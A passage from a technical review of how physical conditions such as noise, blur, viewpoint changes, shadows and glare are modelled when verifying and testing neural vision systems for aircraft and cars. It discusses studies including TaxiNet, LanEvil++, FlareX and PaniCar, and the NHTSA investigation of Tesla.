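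For each image, the team wanted a proof of robustness or a counterexample for every combination of five noise levels (0 to 0.2) and six brightness levels (0 to 0.5). The set for a higher severity contains the sets for all lower ones, so a proof at one severity also holds at all lower severities, and a counterexample also holds at all higher ones. The algorithm starts at the lowest brightness and the highest noise. After a counterexample it moves to the next lower noise level, and after a proof it moves to the next higher brightness, so it follows the boundary between proofs and counterexamples. It made 13,231 calls to Marabou, an open-source verifier, and deduced the other 59% of the results. By comparison, a binary search made 3,915 calls and deduced 62%.

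| Perturbation | Severity | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (β) | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| | 0.2 | 1,044 | 53 | 0 |
| | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise (ε) | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| | 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |
| Contrast (γ) | 0.2 | 1,065 | 80 | 0 |
| | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

The brightness and noise rows cover the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours, and the contrast rows cover all 1,145. One-parameter queries were also much faster. A successful brightness proof took 70 to 84 seconds on average, compared with 1,887 seconds for noise of 0.1.

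Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. At equal severities, it could not have been more vulnerable to brightness than to noise. A brightness shift of b changes every pixel by exactly b, so it lies inside the noise ball of radius b, and any network that is robust throughout the ball is robust to the shift. Similarly, no pixel is further than 0.74 from μ, so a contrast change of 0.2 lies inside the noise ball of radius 0.15, where the verifier proved only four images robust.

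At 0.1, the verifier proved 1,073 images robust to brightness and 14 to noise, so most of the failures require pixels to change in different directions. This doesn't establish that sensor noise is the greater danger on a taxiway. These images have 1,024 pixels, so covering noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would require the ball of radius 0.088 worked out above. At that radius the network is robust on at least 14 images and has counterexamples on at least 325, but the counterexamples may all be coordinated patterns rather than ordinary noise. Testing a few thousand random samples per image would have shown how the network handles ordinary noise, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

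The team finds the brightness and contrast results somewhat reassuring, because outdoor light is hard to predict, while engineers can partly control noise. That seems fair for each condition alone, but the results for combinations look worse. The verifier proved 988 images robust to brightness shifts of up to 0.4 and 235 robust to noise of 0.05, so at least 126 images must have both proofs. It proved only 69 robust to the two together. At least 57 images were therefore proved robust to each condition separately but not to both together, although some of these may be undecided rather than actual failures.

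### Noise limits for runway detection

A network that locates an object needs a different output property because it outputs a box instead of a class. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, uses intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. It requires an IoU of at least 0.5 for every image in the perturbation set. An existing verifier first computes a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates. The paper's method then finds the lowest IoU possible for any box within those ranges.

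They tried this on a small network and 40 synthetic images of the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather:

| Perturbation | Severity | Boxes certified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.0004 / 0.0006 / 0.0008 | 97.2% / 75.0% / 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 / 0.006 / 0.008 | 94.4% / 86.1% / 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.03 | 82.5% / 58.8% / 38.1% |

These severities are tiny. An ordinary 8-bit image stores 256 levels of brightness, so if pixels run from 0 to 1, one step is about 0.004. The largest noise level in the table is a fifth of a step, and the largest brightness shift is two steps. The "contrast" change multiplies each pixel by a factor, so it is closer to a change in exposure.

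The percentages also depend heavily on the verifier. On the same network and images, at noise 0.0006, Cohen and colleagues certified 75.0% of boxes with their exact calculation of the IoU but only 2.8% with a cruder one. A box without a certificate may therefore still be stable.

A landing system may pass the detected box to a second network, which finds the runway's corners in the cropped picture. Cohen and colleagues combined their limits with published ones for such a network by taking the smaller of the two. The detector tolerates noise of 0.0002 with every box certified, but the corner finder tolerates only 0.00000001, so the combined limit is also 0.00000001. Cohen and colleagues call this method naive, and it is probably too generous. If the first network's box moves, the second receives a different crop, which its own proof may not cover. And if each network is certified on 80% of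 images, both may be certified on as few as 60%.

### Blur and vibration

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, and the table of weights is called a kernel. *DeepCert* (2021) uses kernels to model blur from lenses that are out of focus or have grease or water droplets on them. Motion blur needs two parameters, the length and angle of the smear. *Estimation of non-uniform motion blur using a patch-based regression convolutional neural network* (2024) notes that short smears have fewer distinct angles, because a line two or three pixels long can point in only a few directions. Checking every angle at every length would therefore repeat many of the same checks.

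The vibration and the exposure time determine the length of the blur. If a camera turns at 5° per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, the view moves by 0.05°, which is 2.5 pixels when each pixel covers 0.02°. Dim light lengthens the exposure and raises the noise, so blur and noise tend to occur together.

A longer smear changes the kernel in a complicated way, which makes its effect harder to verify. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, were the first to verify networks against camera shake. They make the kernel a linear function of the blur's strength, so that a linear layer in front of the network can apply the blur, as with brightness. In the simplest scheme of this kind, the picture at strength s is s times the blurred picture plus 1 − s times the sharp one. At half strength this gives a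 sharp picture with a faint smear over it, whereas a camera that shook half as much would give a shorter smear. The set may therefore leave out some of the blur it is meant to cover.

Far fewer cases can be proved safe when noise is added to the blur, as the Airbus combinations would suggest. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) verified networks against blur and noise together because real corruption contains both. Across a range of motion-blur angles, they proved 156 to 185 cases safe under restricted blur alone, but only 53 to 126 when the set also included noise.

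The best-grounded blur set comes from a camera's manufacturer. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) studies an airborne infrared system by Elbit Systems that detects new wildfires. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, but the optics spread its energy over a 5×5-pixel patch. The spread varies between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The manufacturer supplied a function, checked in the laboratory, that gives the patch from the fire's position within the pixel (two numbers), the spread and the fire's intensity. The property requires the detector's score to stay above the alarm threshold for every combination of these four parameters.

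The function was too complicated for the verifier, so the team trained a small network to imitate it and placed the network in front of the detector. Of 2,011 queries, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 548, found counterexamples for 212 and reached its four-hour limit on 1,251. In a second experiment, the team varied only the fire's intensity and required that the score never fall below its starting value as the fire got stronger. The verifier resolved all 2,011 of these queries within five minutes each, proving 1,134 and finding counterexamples for 877.

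Strictly speaking, the blur proofs cover only the imitation of the manufacturer's function. Refaeli and colleagues found that the two differed by less than the sensor's noise on validation data, which is good evidence but not a bound for every input. They plan to verify the imitation as well.

### Changes of viewpoint

If a camera moves slightly, the edges in the picture move, and a pixel beside an edge can change from black to white. A norm ball that contains the new view may need a radius close to 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. The set for viewpoint changes therefore needs to be based on geometry.

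Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, provide one for flat scenes such as runways, road markings and traffic signs. A homography is the mapping between two views of a flat surface. For a camera that rotates by R and moves by t, it is

> H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

where K describes the camera's focal length and image centre, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and d is the camera's distance from it. The formula assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the view. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the scene need not be flat.

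The method traces each pixel of the new view back to its position in the base image and interpolates between the neighbouring pixels there. This gives the pixel's value as a curve over a parameter such as the camera's yaw angle. The method samples the curve and fits straight segments above and below it. The curve might still cross a segment between two samples, so the method computes a limit on how fast the curve can change, uses it to find the largest possible crossing, and shifts the segments outward by that amount. The verifier then receives guaranteed bounds on the pixel's value that vary with the angle.

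The share of images certified falls quickly as the angle increases. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it was 76% for yaw of up to 1°, 25% for 5° and 0% for 10°. For traffic signs, Durand and colleagues certified no images under any of six kinds of movement of up to 5° or 1 metre, although 178 of those queries timed out. The share also depends on how the picture's borders are filled, because a turned camera captures things that the base image doesn't contain. For a network that recognises everyday objects, the share at 2.5° of yaw was 34% when the gap was filled with black and 42% when it was filled by reflecting the image.

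They also examined a network for informing pilots whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of the images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. The network's developers had not trained it for robustness. But moving 10 cm should barely change the view from an aircraft 50 metres above the runway, so the 16% may be low partly because robustness is hard to prove.

### What the 2026 verification competition covers

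Most image benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026, the verification competition, use norm balls. Ladner and colleagues describe them for everyday objects, traffic signs and object detection, among others. One benchmark changes anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 values of an image. A few others are closer to physical conditions:

- MetaRoom moves a camera indoors, by about 0.00001 metres or 0.00025°. It passes the verifier only a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, which discards the link between pixels that move together.
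- A distribution-shift benchmark uses a generative network to shear handwritten digits.
- Two more place an image generator in front of the network that they check and vary a few of its inputs. One of these concerns an aircraft on a taxiway, with its sideways position, its heading and two variables for the surroundings.
- Relusplitter, which makes old problems harder, reuses some that involve bias fields (smooth changes of brightness across a picture).

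None of the published benchmark descriptions covers uniform brightness, contrast, blur, shadows or glare, though the organisers were still waiting for some descriptions. A tool's high score is therefore weak evidence that it can handle those conditions. The norm balls are small compared with real noise. The largest radius in the benchmark of specially trained robust classifiers is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is roughly a third of the radius needed to contain Gaussian noise of 0.02 in a small grey image.

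## How are shadows represented, and what do they do to vision systems?

A change of exposure affects the whole picture, but a shadow affects only part of it. Shaded ground still receives light from the sky, so a shadow multiplies the brightness there by some factor instead of turning it black. For the raw pixel values, the formula is

> x′ᵢ = xᵢ(1 − s·mᵢ)

where s is the fraction of the light that the shadow removes. The mask, mᵢ, is 1 for a pixel inside the shadow, 0 for one outside it, and somewhere in between on a blurred edge.

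For a fixed mask, every pixel depends linearly on s, so a verifier can handle a shadow's depth as easily as a brightness shift. The shadow's position is harder to handle. Suppose a shadow that removes half the light moves across the three-pixel classifier's input from the left. The score is −0.2 when the shadow covers pixel 1, 0.2 when it covers pixels 1 and 2, and 0.35 when it covers all three. The classifier is wrong only while the shadow's edge lies between pixels 1 and 2, so an analyst who checked only the sunlit and fully shaded images would miss the failure.

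The analyst could run a separate proof for each position of the edge. A vertical edge can fall between the columns of a 32×32 image in only 31 places. But a straight edge at any angle can divide the 1,024 pixels in up to about a million ways, and most shadows have more complicated outlines. The analyst could instead give each pixel its own s. The set then contains every possible outline, but also chequerboards and speckles that no object would cast, so a counterexample may not be a realistic shadow.

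Shadow edges can also resemble the markings that a vision system is meant to detect. The sun is about half a degree wide, which blurs a shadow's edge by roughly 1 cm for each metre between the object and its shadow. The shadow of a low rail therefore has an edge almost as sharp as a painted line's. Shadows lengthen as the sun gets lower, so a 10-metre lamp post casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is at 45° and a 57-metre one when it is at 10°. A fence's shadow moves across the image as a car passes, but an aircraft's own shadow moves with the camera and can stay in view for the full length of the runway.

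### A darkened polygon

The simplest way to represent a shadow is to draw it onto the picture. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) introduced this method as an attack on traffic-sign classifiers, and *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022) describes its steps. The attacker picks the corners of a polygon and keeps the part that falls on the sign. The program converts the picture to a colour format with a separate lightness channel, multiplies the lightness inside the polygon by a factor k, and converts the picture back. A search then moves the corners until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The factor k sets the severity, with lower values giving deeper shadows, and six numbers set the position of a triangle.

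Wang and colleagues tested values of k from 0.20 to 0.70, and report that 0.43 is the median in a dataset of shadow photographs. A k of 0.43 leaves much less than 43% of the light, because the lightness scale follows human perception and rises roughly with the cube root of the light. A pale surface with a lightness of 80 out of 100 drops to 34 and keeps about 14% of its light, while a mid-grey surface with a lightness of 50 keeps about 18%. A real shadow would remove the same fraction from both, and would look slightly bluer because only the sky lights it. An analyst who wants a physically meaningful shadow depth should therefore apply the formula with s to the raw pixel values.

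The attack is very effective against ordinary classifiers. On a dataset of German traffic signs, with k at 0.43, an undefended network still classified only 9.5% of signs correctly after the search placed the shadow. With the faintest shadow, at k = 0.70, it classified 33% correctly. Wang and colleagues then gave the network a map of the picture's edges as an extra input and trained it on shadowed signs, which raised the 9.5% to 78%. They still consider this too low for a critical task. The 78% also includes any signs for which the search missed a shadow that would cause an error, so a better search might lower it.

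They also treat the shadow as a perturbation inside a norm ball, but the ball has to be very large. The shadow lowers the stored pixel values of the pale surface above from about 0.78 to 0.32, so the ball needs a radius of 0.46. If a picture's pixels all lie between 0.04 and 0.96, a ball of that size around it also contains a uniformly grey image, on which nobody could read the sign.

### A smooth bias field

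A bias field multiplies each pixel by a factor that varies smoothly across the picture, and can also add a smoothly varying amount. Researchers first used bias fields for medical MRI scans, where imperfect equipment makes some areas brighter than others. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, define the factor as a polynomial in the pixel's position. If u and v are the horizontal and vertical positions, each running from 0 to 1, a third-order field is

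> B(u, v) = the sum of a(t, g)·uᵗ·vᵍ, for t and g from 0 to 3

This has 16 coefficients, a(0, 0) to a(3, 3). If only a(0, 0) varies, every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same factor.

The field is linear in its coefficients, so a single layer in front of the network can apply it. As in the Airbus contrast analysis, each image needs its own network. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) used this encoding to analyse networks with up to 6.5 million ReLUs, compared with roughly 8,000 in the Airbus classifier.

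The encoding became a benchmark in the 2022 verification competition, with 16 input parameters, a severity of 0.06 and a limit of five minutes per image (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). The best tool, α,β-CROWN, produced 69 proofs and one counterexample. CGDTest, a testing tool, scored almost as highly by reporting 71 images as robust, and received a penalty for one wrong result.

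The severity of 0.06 applies to the coefficients, so its effect varies across the picture. If each coefficient can move by up to 0.06 from its value for the unaltered image, the brightness can change by up to 6% in the corner where u and v are 0, because only a(0, 0) counts there. It can change by up to 21% in the middle of the picture and by up to 96% in the opposite corner, where all 16 coefficients count in full. Rotating the picture by half a turn before the analysis would therefore change the set of altered images being verified.

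The field also changes too gradually to represent a shadow with a sharp edge. With these coefficients and a 32-pixel-wide image, the factor can change by at most about 0.045 from one pixel to the next along a row or column. To represent the sharp edge of a shadow that removes half the light, it would have to change by 0.5. The 69 proofs therefore cover gradual shading, such as the soft edge of a cloud's shadow, but not the shadow of a rail. Raising the order of the polynomial would allow steeper changes, but the verifier would have to handle more coefficients.

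### Sun and cloud as parameters: the TaxiNet study

In a simulator, the analyst sets the time of day, the clouds and the objects in the scene, and the renderer computes where the shadows fall, so their lengths and directions are consistent with a single sun position. But no simple formula connects these parameters to the pixels, so analysts usually search for failures instead of trying to prove there are none.

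*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) took this approach with TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. TaxiNet's neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The team used its VerifAI toolkit to choose the conditions for each test, run the test in the X-Plane flight simulator and record how far the aircraft strayed.

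Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because some runs started up to 8 metres away, the team gave the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. They varied six parameters:

- distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- sideways distance from the centreline
- heading, up to 30° off
- cloud type, from clear to stormy
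- amount of rain, allowed only with suitable clouds
- time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm

Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. The system met the requirement in 55.2% of just over 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

To find out why, the team plotted the results against each parameter. The system failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off at about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a second runway crosses and interrupts the markings. It was harder to explain why the system did worse at 2 pm under a clear sky than under dark cloud, since the clear-sky pictures were bright and the system performed very well at noon, when the light was brightest.

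Comparing the pictures, Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the view shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow caused the afternoon fluctuations, they kept the aircraft's starting position fixed, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, first with X-Plane's shadows on and then with them off. The fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off.

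This is much better evidence than the plots, because only the shadows differed between the two tests. The switch removed every shadow in the scene, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the aircraft's own shadow, though that was the one the team had seen moving through the picture. The team also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading. All the failing cases then met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller.

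An analysis of brightness alone would probably have missed this problem, because the network did well on the brightest pictures. A polygon search might have found a shadow that causes the network to make errors, but it would not have shown that a similar shadow crosses the camera's view every clear afternoon.

The team then retrained the network on the same number of images, sampled from the full range of conditions. The success rate rose to 82%, or 83% when they spread the samples more evenly, and performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds. The runway crossing remained a problem. The team trained on another set of the same size, with a larger share of images from that stretch and from the start of the runway. This raised the success rate to 86% but made tracking worse elsewhere. Fremont and colleagues call the 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system,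 but note that TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

The researchers originally also varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it because its effect was negligible. That was reasonable for the network they tested. A retrained network may rely on different features of the image, so an engineer should test the tyre mark again before leaving it out of the new network's perturbation set.

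### Shadows that look like lane markings

Tyre marks had a much larger effect in LanEvil++, a July 2026 benchmark for systems that find lane lines. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, built it in the CARLA driving simulator. It contains 90,292 images, of which 40,000 are unaltered training images and the rest are for testing. The benchmark covers 14 types of misleading road appearance in four categories:

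- *Road damage*: cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails
- *Traffic obstruction*: pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles
- *Shadow*: shadows of streetlights, fences, rails and wires
- *Reflection*: reflected sunlight, reflected streetlight and reflections from vehicles

The shadows of rails and wires can mislead a detector, and so can the bright gaps between them, which can look like painted lines. The designers control these shadows by setting the intensity and angle of the light.

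To choose the categories, they first consulted US and UK crash databases, which they say list shadows, dazzling reflections and obstructed views as contributing factors. They then ranked the categories by a "danger level" that combined this evidence with how often each condition appears in large driving datasets and how often it caused failures recorded in logs from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

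Using three kinds of evidence offsets some weaknesses of crash records, but a ranking that includes past failures favours conditions already known to cause trouble. The benchmark is therefore a good source of candidates for a perturbation set, but its average loss does not estimate how much performance drops on an ordinary road.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven conventional lane detectors. They measured accuracy, the share of lane points placed within 20 pixels of the right position, and the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false lanes. The table gives the average loss across the seven detectors, in percentage points.

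| Category | Loss in accuracy | Loss in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 7.20 | 12.80 |
| Reflection | 6.95 | 13.39 |
| Traffic obstruction | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Road damage | 2.59 | 3.92 |
| Whole benchmark | 5.27 | 10.49 |

Zhang and colleagues describe shadows as the most disruptive category. Shadows do reduce accuracy the most, but only by a margin of a quarter of a point, and reflections reduce the F1 score more. The results better support giving both a high priority than ranking one above the other. Some of the loss from shadows may come from the change in light, since a lower or brighter sun alters the whole scene. A test with shadow rendering switched off, like the one for TaxiNet, would separate the two effects.

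The averages also depend on the mix of severities. The benchmark has five severity levels, and the average loss in accuracy rises from 2.51 points at the lowest to 19.07 at the highest. If all five levels counted equally and the loss never fell as severity increased, the overall average would be at least 5.82 points. The reported average is 5.27, so the milder images must count for more.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about what the camera sees, had smaller losses. ChatGPT scored the answers of four such models against the expected ones, and the average score fell by 2.03 points overall and by 0.56 for shadows. This is weak evidence that these models cope better with shadows, because the score measures the quality of written answers rather than how accurately a model locates lane lines. Some of the questions concern the weather or other vehicles, and a model can answer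 those correctly without locating the lane.

The driving tests give more reason for caution. LMDrive, which drives using a vision-language model, steered into the roadside in a simulated scene with a rail's shadow. Across eight scenes from the four categories, it drifted more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds in 77.5% of cases, and in 11.25% without the misleading features. OpenPilot, which uses conventional lane detection, hit a wall in a scene with tyre marks, so a feature that Fremont and colleagues could safely drop for one network was enough to cause a crash with another.

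Zhang and colleagues also drove two small robots around a model road, where an adjustable overhead lamp cast shadows and textured patches imitated road damage. The robot with a conventional detector completed 32 of 40 runs without the shadows and patches, but 9 of 40 with them. The other robot used vision-language models, and its completed runs fell from 23 to 4. The tests used real cameras and real shadows, but the results do not separate the effect of the shadows from that of the imitation road damage.

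### When should an analysis use the worst possible shadow?

The 9.5% result for traffic signs shows how the classifier performs against an attacker who chooses each shadow's shape and position to do the most harm. It gives little idea of how often the classifier would fail on an ordinary sunny day, because natural shadows are not placed to cause errors.

How often a harmful shadow falls on a sign depends on what fraction of the possible shadow positions cause errors. Suppose the shadow takes one new random position each day. If 1% of positions cause an error, the chance of at least one error in a year is about 97%. If only one in a million does, the chance is about 0.04%. A successful polygon search finds a harmful position in both cases. An analyst can distinguish them by also testing a few thousand random positions, which would reveal errors only in the first case.

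The worst case is more relevant when the set contains only shadows that real objects would cast. The shadow of a gantry over a road follows almost the same path on every clear day for weeks. If one position along that path causes an error, the shadow will reach it, and every car that passes at that time may be affected. The same applies to an aircraft's own shadow on a runway that it uses every afternoon. For shadows like these, an engineer should require the right answer at every position, even without an attacker.

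Free polygons are harder to justify as models of expected conditions. They include triangles that only an object floating beside the sign could cast, and a network may fail on those yet handle every shadow it will meet. When a search finds a harmful polygon, the engineer can ask which object and sun position would produce it. If the ODD allows both, the shadow belongs in the perturbation set, however rare it is. If no plausible object could cast it, the failure still matters for defending against deliberate attacks but is not a reason to reject the system for ordinary use.

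## How is glare represented, and what has it done on the road?

A shadow removes light from part of a picture, while glare adds light to it. Engineers use the word "glare" for several of the effects in the earlier hazard table, and four of them matter for the formulas:

- *Veiling glare* is light that dust, scratches or grease on the lens scatter across the picture. It forms a pale layer, usually strongest near the source.
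- *Ghosts and streaks* are smaller and brighter. Light that bounces between the lens elements forms ghosts, often in the shape of the aperture, and smears on the glass draw light out into streaks.
- *Reflections* from wet asphalt, car bodies or windows arise in the scene, so even a perfect lens would record them.
- *Saturation* is the clipping of overexposed pixels at 1, however much more light arrives.

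Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built the *FlareX* dataset for training networks to remove flare from photographs, note that cleaning the lens may reduce scattered light but cannot remove ghosts. Anti-reflective coatings reduce ghosts, but they are expensive and only partly effective. The strength of the veil of scattered light therefore depends on how dirty the lens gets in service, so an engineer who measures it on a new camera will probably set the severity too low.

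### Added light, followed by clipping

One formula covers most of these effects:

> x′ᵢ = min(1, xᵢ + g·mᵢ)

Here g is the strength of the glare, and the pattern mᵢ gives the share of it that reaches pixel i. For an even veil, mᵢ is 1 everywhere and the formula becomes x′ = min(1, x + g). For a ghost, mᵢ is 0 outside a small spot. Water darkens asphalt wherever it does not reflect a light, so the formula for a wet road also needs to darken the pixels. The engineer can do this by multiplying xᵢ by a factor below 1 before adding the reflection.

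The formula should use raw pixel values, because glare adds to the scene's light before the camera applies its tone curve. With the typical curve described earlier, a veil of 0.2 in raw light raises one stored value from 0.5 to 0.67 and another from 0.1 to 0.49. Adding the same constant to both stored values would miss most of this loss of contrast in the dark areas.

As with shadows, a verifier can easily handle the strength g when the pattern is fixed, and ReLUs can express the clipping, as they do for exposure. A change in the sun's position is harder to encode because it alters the whole pattern.

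Clipping can also change whether a classifier is judged robust. The three-pixel classifier withstands any uniform brightening when pixel values are not clipped, but with clipping its score stays at 0.7 only until g reaches 0.4, when pixel 1 saturates. The other two pixels keep brightening, which lowers the score to 0.1 at g = 0.6 and to 0 at g = 0.7, where all three pixels are white and the classifier's answer is wrong.

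### When clipping removes the answer

Take two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.5 for asphalt and 0.7 for a painted line. An even veil affects them as follows:

| Glare (g) | Asphalt | Line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

At g = 0.6 the sums are 1.1 and 1.3, and the sensor records both as 1. If the line could be on the left or the right, the clear picture is either (0.7, 0.5) or (0.5, 0.7), and both become (1, 1). A classifier gives the same answer to identical inputs, so it must be wrong for one of the two scenes. More training or a larger network can't change this. The system could still work out the line's position from unsaturated pixels elsewhere or from earlier frames, if they contain enough of the line.

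Glare this severe violates label preservation. The line hasn't moved, so the correct answer is the same, but it can no longer be recovered from the picture. Formal verification can miss this because it examines one base image at a time. If a classifier happens to answer "left" to a white picture, a verifier may correctly prove it robust to glare of 0.6 for a base image with the line on the left, even though the classifier is right only by luck. To detect this, an engineer can compare the perturbation sets of base images that have different correct answers. If two sets share a picture, no classifier can satisfy the robustness property for both base images.

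Glare can make information hard to recover well before any pixel saturates, because the added light brings its own shot noise. Suppose two dark pixels hold 500 and 700 electrons, with read noise of 5 electrons in each. The difference of 200 is about 5.7 times the noise in it. A veil of glare that adds 8,000 electrons to each pixel leaves the difference at 200 but raises the noise, so the difference is only about 1.5 times the noise. Subtracting the veil afterwards restores the contrast but does not remove the added noise.

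A shorter exposure can prevent saturation if the camera sets it before taking the frame. In the table's last row, halving the exposure gives 0.55 and 0.65, which a classifier can tell apart, whereas darkening the recorded picture makes both values 0.5. An engineer should therefore model the camera's exposure control together with the glare, including the moment after a car leaves a tunnel, when the exposure is still set for the dark.

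Where the answer is unrecoverable, the engineer has three options:

- The system can refuse to answer. The required output then depends on severity. In the two-pixel example, the classifier might have to be right up to g = 0.4 and refuse from g = 0.5, with either response acceptable in between. Without the first requirement, a classifier that always refused would pass.
- The vehicle can use another sensor. Radar measures the echo of its own radio waves, so sunlight does not saturate it.
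- The operational design domain (ODD) can exclude the condition. This is practical for a runway, because an operator knows its direction and can calculate when the sun will be in front of the camera. It is much harder for a car, which may meet the sun at any bend.

### Pasted and rendered flare

Qu and colleagues produced the patterns mᵢ in two ways. For the first, they used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to make 95 types of flare on a black background, with 100 variations of each. They then added the pixel values of these 9,500 templates to those of ordinary photographs and clipped the sums at 1.

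Earlier datasets gave the pasted flare a random position and brightness. Qu and colleagues instead estimate how far away each part of the photograph is and set the brightness with a law of illumination:

> E = I·cos θ/d²

The light that reaches the lens, E, depends on the strength of the source, I, its angle from the direction in which the camera points, θ, and its distance, d. E falls with the square of d, so a lamp twice as far away produces a quarter of the flare. This rule suits street lamps and headlights but not the sun, whose light is equally strong for a camera anywhere on the road. If the software places the sky at the far end of the scene, the rule makes the sun's flare fainter than a lamp's.

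A pasted flare also leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. The shadows may point towards the new sun, a wet road doesn't reflect it, and the exposure stays the same. Qu and colleagues addressed some of these problems with their second method. They built 60 scenes in Blender and moved a virtual camera through each one, first with the flare and then without it. This produced 3,000 pairs of images, in which the flare's shape and position change consistently as the camera moves. Each pair also gives an analyst a base image and an altered version with the same correct answer.

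The team took the components of the rendered flare from a ready-made plug-in and adjusted them by hand, rather than calculating what a particular lens would do. The pictures therefore show plausible flare, but not necessarily the ghosts that the camera on a given aircraft would produce. To reproduce those, an engineer would need measurements like the ones behind the manufacturer's function in the wildfire study.

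Qu and colleagues trained four image-restoration networks on each of five datasets and tested them on real photographs. All four did best when trained on FlareX, scoring 0.2 to 1.4 decibels higher than with the next-best dataset on a standard measure of picture quality. The comparison used the pasted and rendered images together, so it does not isolate the benefit of rendering. It also measures how well a network removes flare, not whether an object detector can cope with it.

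Choosing data for low sun takes particular care because only three of the six flare datasets that Qu and colleagues compare include daytime flare. The 7,000 templates in Flare7K are all for night scenes, so an analyst who used them could report robustness to "flare" without having tested glare from the sun.

### Flashing lights and missed cars

Glare can change many times a second. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied how the flashing lights of emergency vehicles affect object detectors. The study followed 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines. Object detectors are networks that mark the objects in a picture and give each one a confidence score. Software normally discards an object whose score is below a threshold.

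In the main experiment, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 recorded 30 seconds of video of a white Honda Civic fitted with a blue and red light bar. The lights were off for the first 15 seconds and on for the rest. Four widely used detectors then processed every frame. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that a car was present stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and for three of the detectors it sometimes fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the confidence of one detector, SSD, dropped from 0.98 to 0.03.

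The car and camera were the same in both halves of the video, so the lights are very likely the cause. Feldman and colleagues also found the effect with other cameras, in a study of seven commercial driver-assistance systems and 14 flash patterns. It occurred mainly in the dark, and software that tracks objects from frame to frame did not prevent it. Existing flare-removal methods made the pictures look better but did not significantly improve detection, and they were too slow for driving.

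A perturbation set for this condition must contain sequences of images. The engineer can multiply g by a flash pattern that varies over time and include every possible starting point of the pattern. The output property must also cover several frames, for example by requiring the system to detect the car at least once in every five. Suppose the lights flash twice a second and are on half the time. The Tesla camera records 36 frames a second, so each flash lasts nine frames. If the detector misses the car in all nine, a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 7.5 metres without detecting it. An average detection rate of 50% would not show that the misses are consecutive.

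The team's remedy, Caracetamol, runs the original detector alongside a copy that is trained on emergency lights and receives a cleaned version of each frame. With two of the detectors, it raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower end of the confidence range by 0.33, while processing 30 to 50 frames per second.

The experiments do not explain the 16 crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors and used public ones trained on general photographs. They acknowledge that their findings may not match the technical causes of the crashes. Investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. When the team disclosed its results, Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its programme for reporting security bugs. That description is odd, because a police car with its lights on is an expected condition on any public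 road.

### The US investigation of Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust that involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises, and it relies entirely on cameras. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

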